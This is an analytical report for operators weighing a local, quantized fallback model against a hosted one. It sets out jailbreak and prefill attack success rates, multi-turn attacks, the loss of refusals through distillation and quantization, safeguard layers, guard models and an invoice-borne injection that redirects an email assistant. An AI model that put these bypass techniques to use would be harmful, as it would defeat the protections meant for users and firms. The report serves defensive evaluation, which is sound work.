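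These results give little support to the idea that being small makes a local model less safe, despite the poor reputation of small models. Li and colleagues found no general relation between size and safety. Larger models were more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, but less vulnerable in Gemma. Several of these trends rest on only two models, so they don't show that small models are safer either. Klerings and colleagues likewise found that more parameters did not remove the sensitivity to grammar, which got worse with size in three families.

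Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model in the firm's office, may be the most useful comparison. It was safer than two larger models released a year later, GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and Seed-OSS (36 billion), so having only 8 billion parameters does not by itself make a fallback model suspect. However, the tests used uncompressed models, and the firm's copy is compressed to under five bits per parameter.

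The three safest models all reason before answering, and Li and colleagues credit reasoning with much of their robustness. The evidence for this is mixed. Ten of the models can answer with reasoning on or off, so its effect can be compared within the same model. Reasoning consistently helped against the attack on the start of the reply. Under the stronger version of that attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses to none of one dataset's requests with reasoning on, and to 35.2% with it off. With ordinary requests, reasoning often seemed to make harmful responses more common.

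Part of that second result comes from how the study scored responses. It counted a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, and the guard model sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it. For four models, Li and colleagues also give the rate for the final answers alone, on a dataset that includes jailbreaks but without any imitation attack:

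| Model | Reasoning on, harmful reasoning or answer | Reasoning on, harmful answer | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.9% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4% | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.3% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Average | 16.3% | 10.8% | 9.3% |

On the usual score, reasoning raises the rate of harmful responses by seven percentage points. On final answers alone, it raises the average rate by only one and a half points, though the effect is large for some models, and GLM-4.5-Air is clearly better with reasoning on. Which score matters depends on whether users can read the reasoning. If the email assistant hides it, the operator should care mainly about the final answers. An operator who turns reasoning off to get faster replies from an office computer should test the model in that mode, because results with reasoning on may not apply.

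The clearest evidence that post-training matters comes from models that share a base. Alibaba made both a reasoning version and an ordinary chat version of Qwen3-Next from the same base model, and the two differed substantially in safety. They had the same size, architecture and original training data, so none of these can explain the difference. Mistral's two 14-billion-parameter models from December 2025 also differed, but in that pair the chat version was consistently safer than the reasoning version. Safety therefore seems to depend on what the developer did in the last stage of training rather than on whether the result is a reasoning model.

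A later stage of training can undo an earlier one. One example is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek used it to transfer R1's reasoning skill to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that already had Meta's safety training. Li and colleagues compared the result with the slightly older Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With the misleading text at the end of the request, attacks on one dataset succeeded 7.9% of the time against Meta's model and 58.6% of the time against the distilled one. The difference between the two Llama versions may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. DeepSeek presumably didn't intend to remove the refusals, but the new training examples were mostly about reasoning and did too little to preserve them.

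That is the most extreme of five cases. Distillation slightly helped two of the other models against the same attack and made almost no difference to the remaining two, although Li and colleagues conclude that it generally degrades safety once the stronger attacks are included. At least two of the five started from base models, which had little refusal behavior to lose. The name "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B" could easily mislead an operator into assuming that the model kept Meta's safety training, because it sounds like a Llama model with something added.

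**Developer.** Much of the remaining variation is between developers, but a developer's name is only a rough guide. Mistral's chat model of December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than its model of 2023, and Alibaba's and Z.ai's models also improved in 2025. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) graded nine developers in September 2026 on tests that include requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic came first with 73.5 and Mistral last with 17.9. Z.ai scored 59.3, ahead of Google at 50.9, Alibaba at 48.3 and Meta at 33.9. In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next were near the top, and a Z.ai model did worse than a much smaller Llama model. The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tests, but an operator choosing a fallback by developer would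 choose differently depending on which one they had read.

Every attack in the study by Li and colleagues is a single message, so the results probably overstate the models' resistance, especially as fallbacks, which can take over a long conversation. Chang and colleagues at Cisco tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. Their success rates ranged from about 26% against a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters to 93% against Mistral Large 2. A low success rate for single-message attacks therefore does not show that a model will resist a persistent user. Hosted models share this weakness. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that leading hosted models did well on standard benchmarks but much worse under adversarial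 testing.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse its intruder's log, shows how much a model's refusals depend on what it is asked. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites TechCrunch, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set. That result alone suggests the model had little or no safety training.

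CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, much as an operator would, but on far larger machines. It then sent the model 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the 10 tasks in which it had to develop a working exploit for a known software flaw over many steps. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

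The most likely explanation is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse requests that openly state bad intentions, and that requests for exploit development don't contain any such statement. CAISI interprets its own results in roughly this way. If SaferAI's tasks also contained no stated malice, the two findings agree. A request can be dangerous without sounding dangerous, and GLM-5.2 would have scored well on a test made up only of requests that sound dangerous.

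A model that refuses none of these tasks has also not clearly failed. A security team like Hugging Face's could almost take SaferAI's result as a recommendation. For the email assistant, the result is an indirect warning, because an instruction to forward last month's correspondence doesn't sound malicious either.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes its evaluations of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". These evaluations tested for dangerous capabilities, so they probably resemble CAISI's exploit tasks more than its openly malicious requests.

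Z.ai seems to have taken the problem more seriously with its next version, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, so independent confirmation would be valuable. They also reported that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude. But the Claude models they tested had their safeguards in place, and a hosted model's safeguards can include filters that post-training cannot add to a downloaded file.

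## The safeguards a hosted service adds around its model

The third premise of the presumption is that training, not the hosted service around a model, protects an application. An operator relies on this premise when they credit training alone for Claude's resistance in the comparison with GLM-5.3. If the premise is wrong, switching to a local model removes protection even if both models were trained equally well.

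### One request through a hosted service

Suppose the employee asks the email assistant for the fake bank email and says it is for a staff exercise. The assistant sends the request to the provider under the firm's account. Before any model reads the request, the service can reject any settings that callers aren't allowed to choose. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, may then check the request and block it.

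If the request gets through, the provider may add its own instructions to the firm's. Providers do this mainly in their own chat products, and an application that calls the model directly often gets none. The model then answers or refuses, and this is the only step that depends on its safety post-training. Some services also run monitors that read a reasoning model's intermediate steps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI security non-profit FAR.AI, lists such monitors among a developer's safeguards, along with refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. An output classifier can check the answer while the model writes it and cut it off.

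The provider can still act after sending an answer. Its logs may reveal a pattern across many requests that checks on single messages would miss. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A provider can apply the fix for all its customers at once, while a downloaded model keeps the flaw until its operator replaces the file or adds a filter.

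Account suspension could backfire when an application has a local fallback. The account belongs to the firm, so a suspension cuts everyone off from the hosted model, not just the employee who misused it. Routing software may treat the rejected login like any other failure, as Hermes Agent does. The provider's most severe response to misuse would then cause the local model to take over the mailbox, unless the operator had removed rejected logins from the fallback triggers.

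### The same request through a local server

On the office computer, a program such as LM Studio combines the firm's instructions with the employee's message, runs the model and returns whatever it writes. Most of the other steps are missing:

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Local server as installed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what callers may set | The provider decides | Usually few |
| Input classifier | Common, but varies by provider and model | None |
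| Provider's own instructions | Mainly in chat products | None |
| The model's training | Present | Present |
| Output classifier or reasoning monitor | Common, but varies | None |
| Review of logs for misuse | The provider can do it | Only if the firm does it |
| Account suspension | The provider can do it | Only if the firm removes a user's access |
| Fixes for new jailbreaks | The provider applies them | Only if the firm installs them |

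Of the provider's safeguards, only the training comes with the model. The firm can rebuild much of the rest, and it has the advantage over the provider of knowing who its users are and what the assistant is for. For example, a rule against writing any email that asks for a password would be too crude for a general service with millions of users, but it might never inconvenience a small firm. Someone still has to write that rule and add it to the application before the first outage.

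### Who may write the start of an answer

In an ordinary chat request, the caller supplies the instructions and the user's message, and the model writes the whole reply. Some interfaces also let the caller write the reply's first words. This has legitimate uses, such as making every answer begin in a fixed format, but it weakens refusal because a model tends to continue a harmful answer once the answer has begun.

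Li and colleagues found that their misleading text raised the attack success rate against recent safety-trained models by only about 3 to 5 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's request, but by about 35 to 41 points when placed at the start of the reply. A model's good record with ordinary chat requests is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when a caller controls the start of its reply.

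Local servers commonly allow this control, including the software that Li and colleagues used to serve all 32 of their open-weight models. Li and colleagues also list Gemini 3, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as hosted services with features of this kind, and their tests on commercial models confirmed the weakness. However, a provider can withdraw the feature for all users, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

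An employee who has only the assistant's chat window can't use the feature with either model, because the application builds the request. The risk comes from people who can reach the local server directly. If the server accepts requests from any computer on the office network without a password, an employee can bypass the assistant and the firm's instructions. The firm can prevent most of this by letting only the application contact the server, and by having the application build each request itself instead of passing on users' settings.

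### Comparing services with bare models

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, comes close to making the comparison an operator needs. Its score combines five evaluations, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched the index on 1 December. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

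Each model receives harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

The choice of weight can change which model looks safer. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the original version of one of these tests, paired 1,010 adversarial prompts with harmless counterparts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a risk score of 14.1 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 received 21.7 and 5.2. Subtracting each score from 100 and averaging the results with equal weights puts o1 ahead by 86.6 to 82.1. Giving the risk score three-quarters of the weight puts Claude ahead by 84.0 to 82.4. Artificial Analysis calculates its index differently, but the example shows why an operator with a strong view about over-refusal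 should look at the two rates separately.

The index is relevant to fallbacks because of how the models are run. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints, with whatever filters those services apply, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. An operator who switches from a hosted primary to a local fallback usually makes the same change. The difference between the two models' index scores is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how much refusal the operator would lose by switching, at least for uncompressed copies of the models and for the harms that the index covers.

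The first version of the index covers a fairly narrow range of harms. It concentrates on requests that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and it leaves out data privacy, where the right response depends on context. Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls as a subject for a later version. The index is therefore more informative about how models handle openly dangerous requests than about whether an assistant would forward a month of correspondence.

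The rule also means that the index cannot test the third premise. A hosted service might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests while a local model refuses 80. If the service's input classifier blocked 60 of the 95, its model refused 35 of the 40 that reached it. Given all 100 requests without a filter, the hosted model might have refused 90, or it might have refused 70 and done worse than the local model.

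Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the API (the interface through which an application calls the service) from refusals by the model. This helps, but it doesn't show how the model would have responded to requests that never reached it. In the example, the hosted model is recorded as refusing only 35 requests because the classifier blocked another 60 first, and the model might have refused most of those too.

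The same difficulty affects a comparison by the data and testing company Scale AI, which sent 1,849 single-message prompts about cyberattacks to six models (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). Another language model judged an answer to be a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

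A jump from under 1% to 44% would matter a great deal to an operator, whatever caused it. But the 44% describes a single open-weight model, and the closed models differed by a factor of more than ten if the worst of them was near the 16% limit. Hosting alone can't explain that difference, so the training, the filters or both must vary widely between providers.

Developers can test the effect of a service's filters separately from the effect of the model's training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 three levels of access: the ordinary interface with its filters, the interface with safety filters disabled, and a "helpful-only" or base model with neither filters nor harmlessness training. Comparing the first with the second shows what the filters add to a trained model, and comparing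 the second with the third shows what the training does without filters.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the trained model with filters complies with 2% of harmful requests, the trained model without filters with 20%, and the untrained model without filters with 95%. Training then accounts for 75 points of the reduction, or about four-fifths, and the filters for the other 18, but these shares depend on which layer is added first. If filters alone would cut the untrained model's compliance from 95% to 10%, adding them first would credit them with 85 points and training with only 8. So each layer covers much of what the other would miss. Removing the filters in this example still raises compliance tenfold, from 2% to 20%.

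The third premise holds only if removing the filters makes little difference. These comparisons don't show that, and the premise is implausible for services whose developers have invested heavily in filters. It could be nearly true for a hosted service with few filters. Operators usually don't know which kind of service they are using, so they shouldn't treat the primary's good behaviour as evidence about what training alone can achieve.

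### Hosted does not always mean well guarded

A hosted model is not necessarily safer than a local one. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks hosted models by how much it costs an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, because an attacker can then reuse it.

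FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes how the researchers collected more than 60 public jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 attacks guided by experts against each of four models. The results divided the models sharply:

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance |
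|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | more than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | more than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

If each attack counts once, random search succeeded in about 6% of attempts on Grok and 2% on Gemini, while the experts succeeded in 77% and 46%. An employee who copies tricks from a forum is probably closer to the random search, and an expert would find these two services much easier to break than the dollar figures suggest. The dollar figures are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's own software. The tests did not measure how useful the harmful answers would have been.

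Two of the four hosted models had safeguards that an attacker could defeat for less than the price of a cheap laptop. FAR.AI attributes the success of the other two to several independent layers. If an attack has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, it has a one in a thousand chance of getting past all three. If the same disguise gets past every layer, the chance stays close to one in ten, so stacking classifiers that share a weakness would add much less protection than the number of layers suggests.

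The leaderboard did not include a local model, so it can't show whether a fallback would match Grok or Gemini. It does show that hosted models differ in their resistance to misuse. A firm whose primary model is Claude Fable 5 therefore probably has much more to lose by switching to a local fallback than one whose primary is Grok 4.5. The results don't show that the two stronger models are unbreakable, because FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that every system tested was eventually broken, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months.

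Small open-weight models have sometimes beaten hosted ones on less demanding tests. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded Google's open-weight Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, "Very Good" and the hosted GPT-4o only "Good". The benchmark represents a naive or moderately knowledgeable user, which is a fair description of most employees in a small firm. It does not represent a determined attacker, and both models are now old. Still, good training can be enough to resist direct misuse by such users, even without a service around the model.

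### What developers leave to the deployer

Developers of open-weight models often publish a model card, a document that describes the model, its tests and its intended use. These cards are the most direct evidence of whether developers think training is enough. In several of them, the developers state plainly that it isn't, though they differ in how much they ask deployers to do.

Meta's card for Llama 3.1 is the most explicit, and it covers the 8-billion-parameter model that resembles the firm's fallback. Meta says the model is not meant to be deployed on its own and should be part of a system with additional guardrails. It expects developers to add safeguards when the model uses tools. Meta also supplies some safeguards, including Llama Guard, a model that classifies requests and answers. A firm that connects Llama 3.1 to its mailbox without any safeguards is therefore going against Meta's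 advice.

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that developers may have to add safeguards to reproduce the protections in its own services. It also advises against showing users the model's unfiltered reasoning, because it did not train that reasoning to meet its usual content standards. This advice matters even for GPT-OSS-20B, which ranked first in Li and colleagues' comparison. An operator who displays the reasoning to make the assistant seem more transparent could expose harmful text that the final answer leaves out.

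Google's card for Gemma 3 encourages developers to add content safeguards that suit their product and its users, which is weaker than Meta's warning. Mistral's card for its early 7-billion-parameter Instruct model says that the model has no moderation mechanisms. Alibaba's card for Qwen3-8B mostly explains how to run the model and get good results, and has no comparable instructions about safeguards. The lack of a warning is not evidence that the model needs less protection. Alibaba also publishes a family of guard models, Qwen3Guard, which suggests that it sees a use for them.

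None of these cards includes an estimate of how much worse a particular application would be without the extra layers. But in them Meta and OpenAI both reject the third premise in general terms, so it is hard to defend by appealing to the developer's judgement.

### Local guard models

A guard model, often a language model trained to classify text, usually replaces the hosted service's classifiers. Qwen3Guard, for example, takes the user's request and the assistant's answer and reports whether the answer is safe, which category of harm it falls into, and whether it is a refusal. The application can run such a check before the request reaches the fallback model, after the model answers, or both. Checking the finished answer catches a disguised request that produces openly harmful text, but the user has to wait for the result.

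Filters of this kind can work very well. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, its constitutional classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real traffic, and computation rose by about 24%. Anthropic measured these results itself, and it built the filters for its own model, mainly to prevent misuse involving chemical, biological and similar weapons. A firm that downloads a general guard model can't expect the same results.

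Meta reports that, in its own English test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless answers. Harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones, so even a low error rate can block many harmless answers for each harmful one it stops. In the hypothetical outage that sends 10,000 requests to the fallback, a guard with a 4% error rate would block about 400 harmless answers and at most 3 harmful ones.

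The guard is much more worthwhile when the application sends every refused request to the fallback. It would still block about 400 useful answers, or 4% of the answers to the 9,990 harmless requests that the primary wrongly refused, but there would now be 285 harmful answers to catch. If it caught 90% of them, about 28 would remain. The error rate on summaries of office mail may well be lower than 4%, since developers tend to include difficult cases in their tests. An operator can measure it by running the guard on a few hundred harmless answers from the application.

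A guard can also give different verdicts on the same answer, which is why Li and colleagues used the majority of nine verdicts. If each verdict has a 90% chance of being right and the verdicts are independent, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But voting makes errors more likely on answers that the guard usually misjudges, and a skilled attacker will look for those. If each verdict has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 27% of the time.

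Nine checks per answer would be slow on an office computer. The version of Qwen3Guard in that study has 8 billion parameters, as many as the fallback, so running it even once per answer could take about as much memory as the model it protects. Smaller guards exist, but the firm would have to test whether they miss more. It would also have to decide what the application does when the guard crashes or runs out of time. If the application releases the answer unchecked, an attacker can bypass the guard by overloading the computer.

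A classifier trained only to recognise dangerous content would miss the line hidden in the invoice, even if it did that task perfectly. Limiting where the assistant can send mail would protect the firm better against this attack.

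## What quantization does to refusal

Li and colleagues measured resistance to misuse in uncompressed models. The firm's fallback model is compressed, so their finding applies to it only if compression leaves the effects of safety training intact, which is the fourth premise.

Operators compress local models mainly to fit them into memory, and the firm's file is less than a third of the size of the 16-bit original. The model usually loses little ability, so the choice looks easy. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that a third party often makes the compressed copy with a single command, and that people usually check only whether it is still capable and assume that it still refuses what the original did.

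### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. A 4-bit file therefore stores a small integer q for each weight, and one scale s that a whole group of weights shares. In a simple scheme, q runs from −8 to 7 and the formulas are:

s = max|w| / 7

q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s × q

Here w is an original weight, max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group, and ŵ is the weight that the compressed model uses. For a group of three weights, 0.70, −0.31 and 0.04, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10:

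| Original weight | w / s | Stored integer | Weight used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The smallest weight vanishes, because the largest one sets the scale for the group.

Many formats add an offset z, which lets the 16 levels cover a lopsided range:

ŵ = s × round((w − z) / s) + z

If z is the lowest weight, −0.31, the levels span 1.01 in 15 steps, so s is about 0.067. Then 0.70 and −0.31 are stored exactly, and 0.04 becomes about 0.027. Both schemes use four bits, but they produce different errors in the same weights. Real groups contain more than three weights. In Kaya's main format, 64 weights share a scale and an offset, which adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5.

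An operator looking for a model file will mostly see the labels GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program that much local software builds on. GGUF files come in quantization levels such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, where the number is roughly the bits per weight. The firm's file is probably GGUF at one of the 4-bit levels, judging by its size. AWQ and GPTQ are methods of rounding the weights, usually to 4 bits. Both first run sample text through the model and use it to keep the compressed layers' outputs close to the original ones. AWQ also rescales some weights before rounding them.

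The sample text is often ordinary prose, such as encyclopedia articles. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this is a flaw in the usual methods of post-training quantization (PTQ), which means rounding a model after training. These methods minimise the difference between the original and compressed outputs without giving refusals any special weight, so they can keep that difference small and still lose refusals.

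### Files that kept their quality and lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether an operator can skip safety tests when a compressed model still writes well. The study covers six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters at up to seven GGUF levels each, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ files, for a total of 51 pairs of model and format. Six of these are baselines for the other 45, which are compressed.

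Kadadekar tested each file on 735 prompts about ordinary tasks, such as summaries and code, and scored how closely the answers matched reference answers in wording and meaning, and how coherent they were. Another 468 prompts tested safety, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, questions that invite common falsehoods, and questions that invite biased answers.

Kadadekar calls a file a "hidden danger" if its quality score is no more than 2 percentage points below the baseline and its refusal rate is at least 10 points below. An operator who checked only quality would approve such a file. Nine files met the definition, and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop in refusal rate, 68 points, while its score for matching the meaning of the reference answers rose by 8.5. The refusal rate fell by 62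 points in the AWQ version of the same model and by 55 in a GPTQ version of Microsoft's Phi-2. The other four of the seven lost between 12 and 23 points.

The 8.5-point rise in the quality score after the model lost three-quarters of its bits is suspicious, because compression probably did not make the model better at summaries and code. The score may partly reflect something else, such as the length or format of the answers, which would be another reason not to rely on it.

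The GGUF files did much better. The table gives the largest change in refusal for each format, as scored by a model judge. The 68 points came from a different measure. "Rejected" files are those Kadadekar would not deploy after checking both measures.

| Format | Compressed files | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
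| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

The number of bits per weight alone can't explain the gap between Q4_K_M and the two methods at the bottom, since all three use roughly four or five. Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest level that passed throughout, but still recommends a safety review for it. Refusal rates also depend on how refusal is measured. For the rejected Q4_K_M file of Mistral 7B, a search for standard refusal phrases and the model judge gave rates 65 percentage points apart.

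An operator can't fix the problem by choosing a better quality score either. Kadadekar correlated each quality measure with each safety measure as compression increased, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, the two measures rose and fell together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others. Each correlation rests on only a few files, so none means much alone. But a rule such as "approve the file if quality holds" is unreliable when the sign of the correlation varies between models.

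Refusals from damaged files opened in more varied ways and ran longer. Kadadekar combined four such features into an index that flagged all ten files of concern and cleared 23 of the other 35. The index would save most operators little work, because computing it requires both versions' answers to harmful requests. Anyone who has those answers can compare the refusal rates directly, which caught eight of the ten. Kadadekar fitted the index to the same 45 files, so it may do worse on others.

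The study's evidence is narrower than it appears from the numbers. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, worked alone and tested models of at most 7 billion parameters. Every test was a single message in English, and language models judged the answers. As a check, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. It agreed with the original judge on 90% of them, and all ten files stayed in the same class, though two model judges can make the same mistakes.

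The largest losses also came from small models. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the AWQ and GPTQ versions of Mistral lost 16 and 12 points, and neither such version of Qwen2.5 was a hidden danger. A firm with an 8-billion-parameter model should therefore not expect a loss of 68 points, but it should not treat good writing as evidence that refusal is intact.

### Comparing rounding error with random error

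A 4-bit copy of a model has a small error in nearly every weight. If refusal is fragile, any error of that size might weaken it, and how the format rounds would hardly matter. Kaya tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and registered the main tests before collecting the data for them.

Kaya first measured how much answers vary after trivial changes to a model. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same weights gave the same text every time. An 8-bit copy, whose errors are tiny, matched the original's text exactly for only 7% to 35% of harmful requests, and a model judge changed its verdict on 3% to 10% of them. These changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers moved by about one point at most. Many answers are close to the line between complying and refusing, and a trivial error can change an early token and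 therefore the rest of the reply. An operator who finds one request that the original refused and the compressed copy answered has learned almost nothing about compression, because the relevant evidence is a change in the overall rate.

Kaya then measured that change at 4 bits under two conditions. In the first, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. In the second, it received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated the whole reply itself.

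With the opening of its reply supplied, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which model wrote each reply, and estimated a larger rise of 19 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 33. With no opening supplied, the same model showed no clear change. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change with the opening supplied, but when it wrote its own opening, the 4-bit copy complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change under either condition.

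Compression made one model refuse more, probably without improving its judgement. The 4-bit Llama refused plain harmless requests about as often as the original, but it refused 15.2% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%. This comparison was exploratory and used few prompts. If the result holds, the firm would gain some resistance to misuse because the model refuses jailbreak-like wording more often, but employees who phrase legitimate requests oddly during an outage would also be refused more often.

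To separate rounding from mere size of error, Kaya built fake versions of the 4-bit models. The rounding error of a weight matrix W is

E = Ŵ − W

where Ŵ is the compressed matrix. Three fake models had the same errors shuffled among the weights within each group. Three more had random noise of the same overall size. Another had the real error with its sign reversed, W − E, and two others had half and twice the real error. If the models simply reacted badly to being disturbed, the shuffled and random versions should have shifted in the same direction as the real one.

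The six random versions changed compliance little on average, by 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, compared with 6.2 and −10.3 for the real 4-bit copies. Reversing the quantization error appeared to reverse the effect in both models, although neither reversed result was significant alone. In Llama, the effect also grew with the size of the error, from a 5.8-point drop in compliance at half the error to a 17.8-point drop at twice the error.

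Kaya therefore attributes the flipped answers mostly to noise and the change in the rate to the specific pattern of rounding error. This fits the averages well, but the individual random versions moved Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Some random patterns therefore had nearly as large an effect as the real one, and reversing the sign of a fixed random pattern would presumably reverse its effect too. Six patterns are too few to show how unusual the real one is.

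The experiment rules out fairly well a general tendency of these models to refuse less, or more, whenever their weights change slightly. The effect depends on the particular pattern of error in each compressed file. An operator using one file can't average over patterns, and can't predict the effect from the number of bits or a check on ordinary text. At half the real error, Llama predicted harmless text almost exactly as well as before but was already measurably less compliant.

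### Tests of the same model that disagree

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B, and their results seem to conflict. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate fell 23 points for the AWQ version and 21 for the GPTQ version. In Kaya's, the AWQ version complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and the GPTQ version complied 5 points less often. The prompts differed, since Kadadekar counted refusals of plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks. The two also quantized the model with different software, so their AWQ files contain different weights. If the effect depends on the exact quantization errors, sound tests of the two files can disagree, and a published result for one AWQ file is weak evidence about another with the same name.

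The studies agree about Q4_K_M. None of Kadadekar's six files at that level changed by more than 3 points according to the model judge, and Kaya found no significant change in the two models tested. In one of those two, Qwen2.5-3B, another format with the same 5.0 bits per weight raised harmful answers by 4 points when Kaya supplied the opening of the reply, but Q4_K_M did not. These results are the best evidence in favour of the firm's file, if it is in that format. However, they come from a handful of small models, and Kaya warns that nothing measured so far predicts which files will shift.

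For the firm's own family of model, the most relevant evidence comes from Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with four methods and asked each version 1,067 questions that they had selected as difficult to answer safely. A model judge, which agreed with human experts 92% of the time, rated the answers. At 4 bits, the shares it rated safe were:

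| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive parts of the model unrounded, did no measurable harm to Llama but the most harm to Mistral. Human raters confirmed the Llama result, judging 90.6% of the original model's answers safe and 90.8% of the compressed model's. AWQ did best on Mistral. An operator who chose a method from the Llama results alone would pick the worst one for Mistral.

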